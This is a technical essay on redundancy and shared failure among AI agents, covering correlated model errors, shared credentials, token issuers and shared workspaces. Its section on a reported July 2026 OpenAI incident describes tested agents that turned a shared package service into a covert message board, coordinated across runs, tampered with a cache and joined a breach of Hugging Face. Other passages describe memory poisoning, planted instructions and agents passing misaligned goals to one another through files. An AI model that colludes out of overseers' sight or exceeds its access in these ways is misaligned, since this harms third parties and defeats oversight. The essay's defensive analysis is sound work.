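Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and a vote masks the mistakes of any one version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts the theory and the experiment that cast doubt on this approach. Eckhardt and Lee argued in 1985 that we can't assume versions fail independently, even when the teams have no contact, because the teams all work from the same specification and are prone to the same misreading on some inputs.

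The invoice reviewers can illustrate the argument. Suppose 10% of wrong invoices are hard to judge. Each reviewer misses 20% of the hard ones, at random, and none of the others. Each still misses 2% overall, but both miss 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004, ten times the independent rate, without sharing a key, a server or a database. In general, if θ is the probability that a reviewer misses a particular invoice, and p is the average of θ, then

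P(both miss) = average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

Any variation in difficulty therefore raises the joint rate above p², as long as both reviewers find the same invoices hard.

Adding a third reviewer would lower the joint rate from 0.004 to 0.0008 in this case, but only to about 0.0037 under the beta-factor model, where shared causes affect every reviewer. An operator who has measured only pairs of reviewers can't tell which reduction to expect.

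In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. Versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in particular geometric calculations, caused the majority of the coincident failures.

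Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 cases. In the million-case test, two or more of the programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of these failures were due to ambiguous or especially difficult parts of the specification. At the invoice company, both reviewers could similarly misread an unclear rule about which price differences to accept, even if different teams had written their prompts.

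Voting still cut the average number of failures by about two-thirds, from 387 in a million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. But if the failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs, so multiplying the separate failure rates would have overstated the improvement by a factor of several hundred.

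### Errors that language models share

Separate credentials, tools and processors do not remove the errors that models share because they resemble one another. If each of two models fails with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

When p is small, ρ and β are nearly interchangeable, so a measured correlation can serve as a rough estimate of a missing β.

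*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. After adjustment for accuracy, models from different developers agreed only about 2 to 7 percentage points less often than models from the same developer. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, but the paper found no publicly stated connection between them, so an inventory would have listed two different developers and missed the similarity.

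Studies of AI judges often convert the correlation into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, used 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36, equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes. By this formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduced the correlation but did not remove most of it.

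If the invoice reviewers' misses had a correlation of 0.34, their joint miss rate would be about 0.0071, three times the estimate with β = 0.1. This is only an illustration, because judging product labels is a different task from checking invoices.

The dependence also shows up when all the components fail together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

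*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. These correlations describe the direction and size of forecasting errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for missed invoices.

An operator can choose models that share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 703 pairs from 38 models. They estimated how much structure two models' answers have in common by measuring how much a compression program could save by compressing the answers together. They then measured shared wrong answers on separate tests, using a score on which zero means no more agreement than chance. The score was 0.167 for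 the pairs with the most similar structure and 0.086 for the least similar, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce. How much the answers differed in meaning had almost no effect, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139. These results are correlations between existing models.

Pairwise figures can also make a large group look safer than it is. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. Chen also proves that groups with the same individual error rates and the same pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member is wrong, as the two kinds of invoice reviewers did. When every member is wrong, no vote or other way of choosing among their answers can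 be right.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) applies the same reasoning to budgets. Drawing more samples from a model works better than giving one agent more time to think if failures shared across many samples are rarer than the errors that remain after long thinking. For the invoice company, this means a second reviewer may be a worse use of the budget than a more thorough first one.

### How many trials an estimate takes

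Testing the pair has the same limits as testing a single reviewer. If none of n planted invoices gets past both reviewers, the joint miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that limit is 1%, which is of little use because it is 25 times the 0.04% expected if the reviewers' errors were independent. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.04% takes about 7,500 invoices without a joint miss.

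The smaller test can mislead. A pair with β = 0.1 and a joint miss rate of 0.0023 has an even chance of having no joint misses in 300 invoices. The larger test is hard to pass. If the true rate were exactly 0.0004, the company should expect three joint misses in 7,500 trials and would have only a 5% chance of seeing none.

Once joint misses do appear, the company can estimate β directly. If n₁ is the number of invoices that exactly one reviewer missed and n₂ the number that both missed, the usual estimate is

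β = 2n₂ / (n₁ + 2n₂)

The factor of 2 is there because two reviewers fail in each joint miss. Suppose 1,000 planted invoices produce 36 single misses and 2 joint misses. The estimate of β is 4/40 = 0.1, but with so few joint misses, the 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.3. Even with Chen's 17 joint failures, the interval around the 5.2% runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The formula assumes that both reviewers see every invoice. If the company saved money by running reviewer B only on invoices that A had missed, it would never see the misses that B alone makes. In the same example, it would find about 18 single misses and 2 joint ones, and the formula would give 0.18. The right estimate for this design is the fraction of A's misses that B repeats, which is 2/20, or 0.1 as before. According to the procedures of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the same problem arises with pumps and valves,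 because event records often do not show how a plant tested its equipment.

### Where values of β come from

Plant engineers rarely have enough joint failures of their own to estimate β, the shared fraction of failures, so they borrow it from collections of failure events such as the NRC's common-cause failure database and the international ICDE database. They then multiply it by the failure rate of the equipment in their plant. β is convenient because estimating it does not require a count of the occasions on which the equipment worked, which event records usually lack. Another source is the standard IEC 61508-6, which Tunctürk and colleagues cite for their shared-cause term. Engineers use its checklist to score their defences against common-cause failure and read off a value of β.

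Borrowing a ratio assumes that it holds in the new setting. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, object that the usual ratio models also treat all components in a group as alike and ignore what particular components share. They split the ratio by cause. In their example, which uses made-up event counts, pump 1 shares a maintenance team and location with pump 2 but only an installation procedure with pump 3. Shared failures make up 3.9% of failure events for pumps 1 and 2 and 0.1% for pumps 1 and 3, a nearly fortyfold difference that a single average would hide.

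The same division would suit the invoice reviewers, since it could give a shared prompt template and a shared model family separate values. It needs records of what caused each failure, including failures of one component alone. The NRC's database has included the causes of single failures since 2004.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable event database or a validated checklist for AI agents. Tunctürk and colleagues leave estimating their shared fraction to future work, and suggest using the models' disagreements on new test cases. The studies of correlated errors give ratios for wrong answers but not for outages. The value of 0.1 for the invoice reviewers comes from hardware and may not apply to software at all. Until the company has better data, it can calculate Q for every β that its own tests haven't ruled out. In the 1,000-invoice example, β could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.3,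 so Q is between about 0.0006 and 0.0062 before adding the server's 0.003.

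## Shared credentials

The joint miss rates above apply only while both invoice reviewers are running. Suppose they check each invoice on its due date, and their shared service account is down for one working day in a year of 250. On that day, the company pays every wrong invoice that falls due. With β = 0.1, and leaving out errors from the supplier-record server, the joint miss rate is

0.004 + 0.996 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.0063

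That is 63 in every 10,000 wrong invoices, compared with 23 if the account never failed. If each reviewer had its own account, and each failed independently for one day a year, the rate would be about 25 in 10,000, because at least one reviewer would almost always be working.

### Expiry, revocation and lockout

Agents that share a credential all lose access when it expires, an administrator revokes it or a service blocks it. GitHub's programming agent, Copilot, had an outage of this kind on 27 February 2026. According to GitHub's *Incident with Copilot agent sessions* (2026), a credential for one internal component expired, and about 87% of attempts to start or use an agent session failed over 53 minutes. A team that used one session to write code and another to check it could easily have lost both, although nothing was wrong with the model.

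GitHub responded by extending automatic renewal and adding warnings before a credential expires. These measures address the root cause but not the coupling, and they may not catch every expiry. GitHub (2025) had already begun automating the renewal of internal certificates after one expired in November 2025, three months before the Copilot credential did. According to *Incident History*, a copy of GitHub's status reports, the November expiry stopped all Git operations, which programmers use to fetch and save code, for about an hour.

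In March 2026, an authentication fault twice cut Copilot's agent service off from its database. On average, about 53% of requests failed in the first outage and 99% in the second. GitHub's *Issues with Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) attributes the second outage to an incomplete repair of the first. Retries of failed requests added to the load.

Separate regions did not prevent a joint failure at GitHub. On 19 March, GitHub (2026) reported on the status page for its US environment that engineers were fixing a credential problem "across impacted environments". Pingoru's *GitHub Enterprise Cloud EU incident* (2026), a third-party copy of the European status page, shows the same problem starting in the same minute. The two environments may have shared a credential, or the same faulty procedure may have affected separate ones. An operator with a main agent in one region and its backup in the other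 could have lost both.

Replacing a credential can cause an outage too. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Phillip Jones, 2025) describes how engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, changed the keys for a storage service. They mistakenly sent the new keys to a development copy of the service, then deleted the old ones. All writes and about 35% of reads failed for 67 minutes, and several other products that relied on the storage failed partly or completely. The first symptoms appeared an hour after the deletion, because the change took time to spread through the system. The engineers couldn't see which key the live service was using, and during the outage they sent another new key to the wrong copy. They now check the logs to confirm that the new key is in use before they delete the old one.

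When two agents share an account, one agent's mistake can also block the other. Many services lock an account after several failed logins. Suppose the invoice company changes the account's password but gives the new one only to reviewer A. Reviewer B keeps trying the old password until the service locks the account, which also stops A. Separate accounts would prevent this cascade. If the agents share a key, a limit on requests per key can also let one agent block the other.

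Separate keys don't help if the fault is in a limiter that applies to every key. GitHub (2025) reported that on 15 September 2025, a partly installed setting caused a global rate limiter to reject all Copilot requests for 25 minutes.

### Theft

A thief can use a stolen credential for everything it permits. In August 2025, attackers used credentials stolen from Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect Drift to their other systems through OAuth tokens, which give one program access to another without a password. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* says the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They later got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

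*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. They exported data from many companies' accounts with Salesforce, a service for managing customer records, and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. Neither figure measures the reach of a single token. The attackers took many tokens that Salesloft kept in one place, so giving each customer separate tokens did not protect against this theft.

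Cloudflare was one of the customers, and its case shows how much a single credential can expose. According to Cloudflare (2025), an attacker used the credential for the Drift connection to enter its Salesforce account on 12 August. Five days later, the attacker copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted keys into their messages, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse.

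On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the theft by revoking every token that connected Drift to Salesforce, whether or not the attackers had used it. Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product as a precaution. Salesloft said its own AI agents were "not impacted", because they could keep using data copied before the disconnection. Redundant agents working from the same outdated records could all make the same mistake.

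The 2026 compromise of LiteLLM is closer to the invoice company's situation, because LiteLLM is software for model gateways. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public package library for Python, on 24 March. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. They searched the machines that ran them for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent what they found to the attackers.

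heise's *Supply chain attack on LiteLLM* (2026), citing the security company Snyk, reports that the attack began with a LiteLLM maintainer's login, stolen through an earlier attack on Trivy, a security scanner in LiteLLM's release pipeline. The security firm Hudson Rock later linked stolen files to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 organisations. Both figures are security vendors' estimates of exposure, and the stolen secrets were not necessarily used.

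LiteLLM told affected users to replace every secret on the machine. An operator with keys for two model providers on one gateway would have to replace both, and could lose the main model and its fallback at the same time. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected by the theft because the image specifies exact versions of its components, so it did not install the malicious ones.

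### Logs, approvals and sub-agents

If two agents share an account, a tool's log may show only the account's name. When the payment program records a hold, the invoice company can't tell whether one reviewer caught the error or both did, which it needs to know to estimate β. If a reviewer uses the account to do something it should not, the company has to stop both reviewers until it finds out which one was responsible.

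Poor logs also lengthen outages. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) quotes a network administrator whose company had a major outage because an AI agent was using an expired credential. The company had almost no records for its non-human accounts, so tracing the cause took a long time. Outsiders can't check the story because the administrator is anonymous, and the quotation comes from a survey by 1Password, which sells credential management.

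A shared account can also let one agent bypass a second agent's approval. Suppose the invoice company has one agent propose changes to suppliers' bank details and a second agent approve them. If both use the same account, the first agent has permission to do both. A hidden instruction in a supplier's email could lead it to change the bank number and approve the change without the second agent ever seeing it. The record would look the same as a genuine approval. A system that rejects approvals from the proposing account would prevent this, but it would also block the second agent's genuine approvals. This argument is based on how account permissions work, not on a documented incident.

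The same problem arises when an agent passes its own key to each sub-agent it starts. Every sub-agent then has all the parent's permissions, and the operator can't revoke the key for one without stopping the rest. Yang and colleagues point out that the danger of an attack depends on both which agents the attacker can reach and what authority the attacker gains through them. A sub-agent that only summarises suppliers' emails is therefore as dangerous as its parent if it holds the parent's key.

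Sub-agents can also gain authority without holding a key. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes compromised agents that give a false identity or exaggerate their permissions to the agent directing the work, which believes them without checking. Microsoft added this failure mode to its list after a year of testing deployed agent systems by attacking them.

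### Surveys of how agents log in

Vendors of security products paid for most of the available figures. Aembit, which sells access controls for software and AI agents, commissioned a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry non-profit, published in March 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 52% of organisations gave agents an application or workload identity, while 43% used a shared or generic service account. Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026) reports that 31% said agents sometimes acted under a human user's identity. The categories overlap, so an organisation in the 43% may use shared accounts for only some of its agents. The CSA's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), reports that 68% of organisations can't clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

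Strata Identity, which sells identity software, sponsored a second CSA survey, which Olden (2026) announced for the company on 5 February. The company reports that 35% of respondents rely on shared service accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 44% use or plan to use static API keys, which stay the same until someone replaces them, and that 28% can reliably trace an agent's actions in every environment. Strata Identity presents the 44% as current use, which makes static keys look more common than the CSA's wording supports.

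1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in May and June 2026. It reports that 40% of the developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended, and that 86% of respondents had experienced credential problems with non-human identities. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 24,008 different secrets in exposed MCP configuration files, according to Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*.

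None of these figures measures how often agents that are meant to cover for one another share a credential. Shared accounts seem common enough that operators should check for them, but operators can't work out from the surveys how much redundancy they have lost.

### Giving each agent its own identity

The main remedy is to replace the shared account with a workload identity for each agent. The operator registers reviewer A and reviewer B as separate programs, each with an owner. When reviewer A starts, the platform running it confirms its identity to a token issuer, which returns a signed token that expires after, say, an hour. A's software requests a new token before the old one expires. The supplier-record server checks the token's signature, expiry time and permissions on each request. If a service accepts only API keys, GitGuardian recommends a different key for each agent.

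Each token should permit only what the reviewer's job requires. A reviewer needs to read supplier records and place holds, but not to edit the records or lift the other reviewer's holds. Each token should also work with only one service, so that someone who steals it from the supplier-record server can't use it to access the payment program.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a token, but they may not prevent the damage. Copying Cloudflare's support cases took about three minutes, so a one-hour token would have been long enough. The earlier days of exploration would have been harder, since the attacker would have needed new tokens. But many OAuth systems also use refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens. A short lifetime gives little protection if the thief takes the refresh token too. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both access and refresh tokens.

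When an agent starts a sub-agent, it should request a token with narrower permissions for it instead of passing on its own. The internet standards body IETF published a method for this in 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. The new token can name both the party that is acting and the party it acts for, so a log can show that a sub-agent read a record on behalf of reviewer A. The operator can then withdraw the sub-agent's access and leave A running. This works only if the service that carries out the action receives both identities. Yang and colleagues warn that a later summary or handoff can lose the origin and authority of a request even when each exchange is valid by itself. Microsoft advises verifying an agent's identity cryptographically and never granting extra permissions because an agent claims a certain role.

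An agent that proposes changes and the agent that approves them need separate accounts, and the approval system has to reject approvals from the proposer. It should also reject approvals from any sub-agent acting for the proposer, because the proposer could otherwise start a sub-agent with a new identity and have it approve the change. The system can detect this from the delegation record in the sub-agent's token.

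Finally, operators should keep keys out of places an agent can read. An agent that can run commands can often read environment variables and configuration files, and so can a malicious package on the same machine. A separate program can instead add the credential to each request after it leaves the agent's environment. A compromised agent could still misuse its access through that program, but it could not copy the key and use it elsewhere. Microsoft reports that more than 1,800 exposed installations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, leaked API keys and other credentials within a week of its launch.

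Giving each component a separate identity makes single failures more common but joint failures rarer. If two independent keys each fail on 1 occasion in 1,000, at least one fails on about 1 occasion in 500, but both fail on only 1 in a million. The company also has more credentials to manage, which many organisations already struggle to do. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* (2026) reports that 76% of organisations in a SANS survey had seen growth in non-human identities, while their controls had not kept pace. The two keys are independent only if the company renews them separately, which depends on its operating procedures.

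### The token issuer as a shared component

Two reviewers with separate identities still share a dependency if both identities come from the same issuer. If the issuer stops working, neither reviewer can renew its token, and an attacker who takes control of the issuer can create tokens in both reviewers' names. A secrets vault, which stores keys and gives them to programs on request, creates the same dependency, as does a gateway that keeps provider keys away from the agents. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers exploited a flaw in the LiteLLM gateway's key-checking code to read database tables with sensitive information, days after LiteLLM disclosed the flaw in April 2026.

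An outage at Cloudflare in June 2025 shows how far such a failure can spread. A storage service that many of its products used for authentication and configuration failed, disrupting those products for 2 hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to the service's underlying storage, which depended partly on another company's cloud that had an outage that day.

One response is to give each reviewer a separate issuer, so that B can still renew its token when A can't. But the two issuers may still share a dependency. In October 2023, GitHub's regional authentication system for Codespaces, its online programming environments, hit limits at a third-party service that it used worldwide. The outage affected 67% of users over almost three hours, and GitHub (2023) attributed the extra load to the addition of a new region.

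A service that can't reach the issuer can also keep accepting recently expired tokens for a grace period. Cloudflare's failed key replacement in March 2025 is a loose parallel because cached copies of files remained available while requests to the storage itself failed. But the service can't learn of revoked tokens during the grace period. An attacker who can block the connection to the issuer could also keep using a stolen token until the grace period ends.

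The operator can instead make services fail closed, refusing every request they can't verify. This is the safest choice against a stolen token, but if both reviewers share a credential issuer, they stop working soon after it does.

The table applies these choices to an issuer outage as long as Cloudflare's in June 2025. The assumptions are that tokens last an hour, that the reviewers renew them after 30 minutes, and that services checking a token contact the issuer only if it has expired. Each token therefore has between 30 and 60 minutes left when the outage starts.

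| Arrangement | Working time lost | How long a revoked token can still work | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer, failing closed | Both reviewers lose 88 to 118 minutes | Up to 1 hour | Joint outages |
| One issuer, four-hour grace period | None | Up to 1 hour, or up to 5 hours if the issuer is down | More time for a thief |
| Separate issuers, failing closed | One reviewer loses 88 to 118 minutes | Up to 1 hour | A second issuer to run and secure |

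### Choosing for the invoice reviewers

At the invoice company, failing closed lets wrong payments through, because the payment program pays unless it finds a hold. A longer grace period would make this less likely, but it would be better to change the rule so that the program pays only when at least one reviewer has completed its review and neither has placed a hold. If a content filter cuts off a reviewer, a default message from the software around that reviewer must not count as a completed review.

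Under this rule, one reviewer can fail without delaying payments. Invoices that come due during the failure get only one review, so their miss rate rises from 0.23% to 2%. If both reviewers fail, payments wait. In the example at the start of this section, waiting would bring the joint miss rate back down from 0.63% to 0.23%, even if the reviewers still shared an account. The company would pay one day's invoices late, but it could avoid most of that delay by reviewing invoices several days before they are due, so that the reviewers have time to catch up after a short outage.

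The company therefore gains little from a grace period and can let access fail closed. It still needs separate identities, because the new payment rule does not prevent theft or make the logs clearer. Whether it also needs separate issuers depends mainly on the risk of theft. An attacker who controlled a single issuer could record clean reviews in both names and lift any holds. If the payment program accepted tokens for reviewer B only from a second issuer, the attacker could act only as A, and B's hold would still stop the payment. This is probably worth the extra work if the company pays large invoices. A smaller company may only need a person to approve the largest payments through an account that the issuer does not control.

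The gateway stores both provider keys, so they would still be in one place even if the reviewers had separate issuers. The company could move B's key to a separate program that sends B's requests straight to provider 2. The reviewers would then have different identities, issuers and routes to their models, but both would still read the same supplier records.

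## Shared tools, data and workspaces

The invoice company's reviewers now have separate accounts and separate routes to their models, but both still look up suppliers on the same server. A shared resource can weaken a redundancy group in four ways. If it stops working, every agent that needs it stops too. If it returns wrong data, the agents can agree on a wrong answer. If agents can write to it, one agent's changes alter what the others read. And if agents can see traces of each other's activity there, they can exchange information even though the operator wanted them to work separately.

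A stoppage is the easiest of these to notice. The other three may make the agents look more reliable, because agents that read the same wrong data, or each other's conclusions, disagree less often.

### How each effect arises

Late on 4 July 2026, OpenAI lost a package service, which stores software libraries for other programs to install. Research runs that depended on it could not install anything until engineers brought a rebuilt copy online about a day later. If the supplier-record server failed in the same way, neither invoice reviewer could check a bank number. The company's new rule would hold payments only if a review without a successful lookup counts as incomplete. A server that returns an empty list instead of an error is more dangerous, because a reviewer might report that it found no discrepancy.

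Wrong data often reaches agents through a retrieval index, a searchable collection of passages. Software picks the passages that best match a question and adds them to the model's input. If the company's index still holds last year's price list, both reviewers will accept last year's prices. Filtering the passages by relevance doesn't help. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, gives the example of a stored note that Alice graduated in 2015 when the source gives 2012. The false note is as recent and relevant as a true one would be, so a search that works well will return it to every agent that looks up her graduation year.

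When several programming agents work in one directory, they overwrite each other's files. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), tests also start to fail for reasons unrelated to the task at hand. If one agent is checking another's code, its verdict may apply to a mixture of versions that nobody intends to release. Shared memory carries the same risk, because one agent can save a guess that another later retrieves as a fact.

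Agents can exchange information without any messaging feature if one can change something that another can see. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents misaligned goals through their instructions. The agents could store those goals for a later agent to pursue, even one built on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory tool, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. At the invoice company, reviewer B could tell that A had already checked a supplier even if the supplier-record server only displayed the time of the last lookup.

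### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

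OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container, a closed environment with its own files and tools, and most had no direct internet access. The runs still needed software libraries, so OpenAI hosted an internal package service, Artifactory, and gave many runs the same credential for it. Hosting the service internally reduced contact with outside systems, as intended, but it also meant that supposedly separate runs all used one service.

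The agents ran in separate containers but shared Artifactory, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, is not explicitly designed to keep its users' activity apart. Even before any of them tried to communicate, agents could see which packages others were installing. The permissions needed to install a package were also enough to leave a message.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first known request for help, a note asking for a file it could not reach. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. On 27 June, responders following up a security alert found agents in an evaluation using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several such signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The volume of the agents' activity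 caused the outage of 4 July.

OpenAI rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July. It removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and restricted the requests agents could make. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new board on the rebuilt service. The repair had fixed particular flaws but left the runs coupled, because they all still used one service where they could see each other's traces.

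The agents' training also contributed. OpenAI later found that agents had learned to use improvised channels in rare cases during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The agents would therefore probably have looked for another channel if OpenAI had closed only the one they were already using.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new evaluations. Over 50 of them found the board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

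Faulty tasks helped bring the agents together. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams. This matters for anyone who runs a task several times to see how often a model succeeds, because the results are no longer independent once the agents share their findings.

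The service also kept material between runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found data that earlier agents had left in its cache and used it to regain administrator access. Earlier in the month, agents had replaced a trusted item in the cache with one of their own. Any run that requested the trusted item could have received the replacement, although OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

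On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the evaluations and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It then cut the research containers off from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining support services, and has expanded automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It plans to treat unauthorised coordination between runs as a trigger for escalation. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

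Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that estimate, because the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover the company's remedies. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lacked a small part of the communication. The totals are therefore approximate, but OpenAI and the investigators both document that the agents under investigation used the service to communicate.

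### Experiments on interference

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) provides the clearest test of a shared workspace. A manager agent divided a programming job among two or four other agents. In one arrangement, each agent had its own git worktree, a separate working directory and branch that draw on the same stored project history. In the other, all the agents shared one workspace and relied on instructions to avoid interfering with each other. The table gives the scores with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in per cent.

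| Arrangement | Reproducing research papers | Writing Python libraries |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 57.2 | 53.1 |
| Several agents, one workspace | 55.5 | 56.1 |
| Several agents, separate worktrees | 63.3 | 59.1 |

Separating the agents improved results by 7.8 points on the first task and 3.0 on the second. On the research papers, the agents sharing one workspace did slightly worse than a single agent, so interference cancelled the benefit of the extra agents. The result shows that instructions are a poor substitute for isolation, but because these agents were dividing a job rather than covering for one another, it doesn't show how often two redundant agents would fail together.

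*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) tested whether a malicious instruction planted in the observations of one simulated robot, Alice, would affect a second robot, Bob. By default, one request to the model contained both robots' observations and returned actions for both. With this setup, the instruction affected Bob in all five runs of one test and three of five in another. When each robot had its own request, the instruction no longer spread from Alice to Bob, even though they still shared a planner, a verifier and a memory. But separate requests did not protect a robot whose own observations contained the instruction, so they would do little for two agents that read the same poisoned source. Each condition had only five runs, so these rates are unreliable.

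Several studies have poisoned the memory itself. *ConsistencyGate* used memory stores in which half of the entries were false, then asked questions that depended on them. The answers' F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match with the reference answer, fell to 0.474, 0.227 and 0.338 on three sets of questions. A real store is unlikely to be half wrong, so this is a severe case.

*AgentCanary* (2026) planted risks in agents' persistent memory before giving them ordinary tasks. Most agents trusted what they retrieved and rarely examined it as carefully as new external input. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted much better than the others, so the choice of model can matter when stored content looks suspicious. A wrong but plausible bank number has far fewer signs that something is amiss.

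Summaries can hide the signs that something is wrong. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran matched pairs of conversations among agents, one with hostile content and one with neutral content. Summaries of the hostile conversations could pass the usual toxicity detectors and still make later agents more hostile than agents in the neutral ones. Removing the hostile content before the agents summarised it greatly reduced this effect, but cleaning only the finished summary could leave the effect in place. Summaries could hide problems with facts in a similar way. For example, a note that reads "bank details confirmed" doesn't show that the confirmation came from an unverified email.

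The evidence is weakest for the effects that matter most for redundancy. Yang and colleagues sort attacks on multi-agent systems into eight recurring types and describe the main evidence as sparse for two of them: steering an agent through its peers or stored state, and interference through shared resources. For interference through shared resources, they cite only one direct demonstration in the more established literature, in which blocking behaviour spread from agent to agent. They also found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

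### Checking the reasoning but not the record

Suppose a supplier's record contains a fraudster's bank account number, and an invoice arrives with the same number. Reviewer A compares the two, finds a match and approves the invoice. If reviewer B reads the same record, it can catch mistakes in A's reasoning, such as overlooking two transposed digits or checking the wrong supplier. But here A reasoned correctly from a false record, and a more capable reviewer would reach the same conclusion more reliably.

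For the same reason, a third reviewer on the shared server would add little. Every reviewer can read the record correctly and still be misled about the supplier if the record is wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that agreement between agents is not independent support if they share a retriever or a poisoned source.

Technical checks on the record have the same limitation. A checksum or digital signature can show that nobody has altered an entry since someone saved it. In their study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues point out that such checks do not cover an entry's origin or meaning, so an unaltered entry may still be false. They list checking an agent's beliefs against the outside world as one of the controls that would have reached most of the failures.

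A second reader can sometimes catch a bad record. B might notice that a supplier in Leeds suddenly has an account in another country, because that clue is in the record itself. The company can ask B to look for such signs but can't rely on them, since a careful fraudster would choose a plausible account.

### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy covers all four effects, so the choice depends on which of them would defeat the redundancy group.

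| Remedy | What it limits | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
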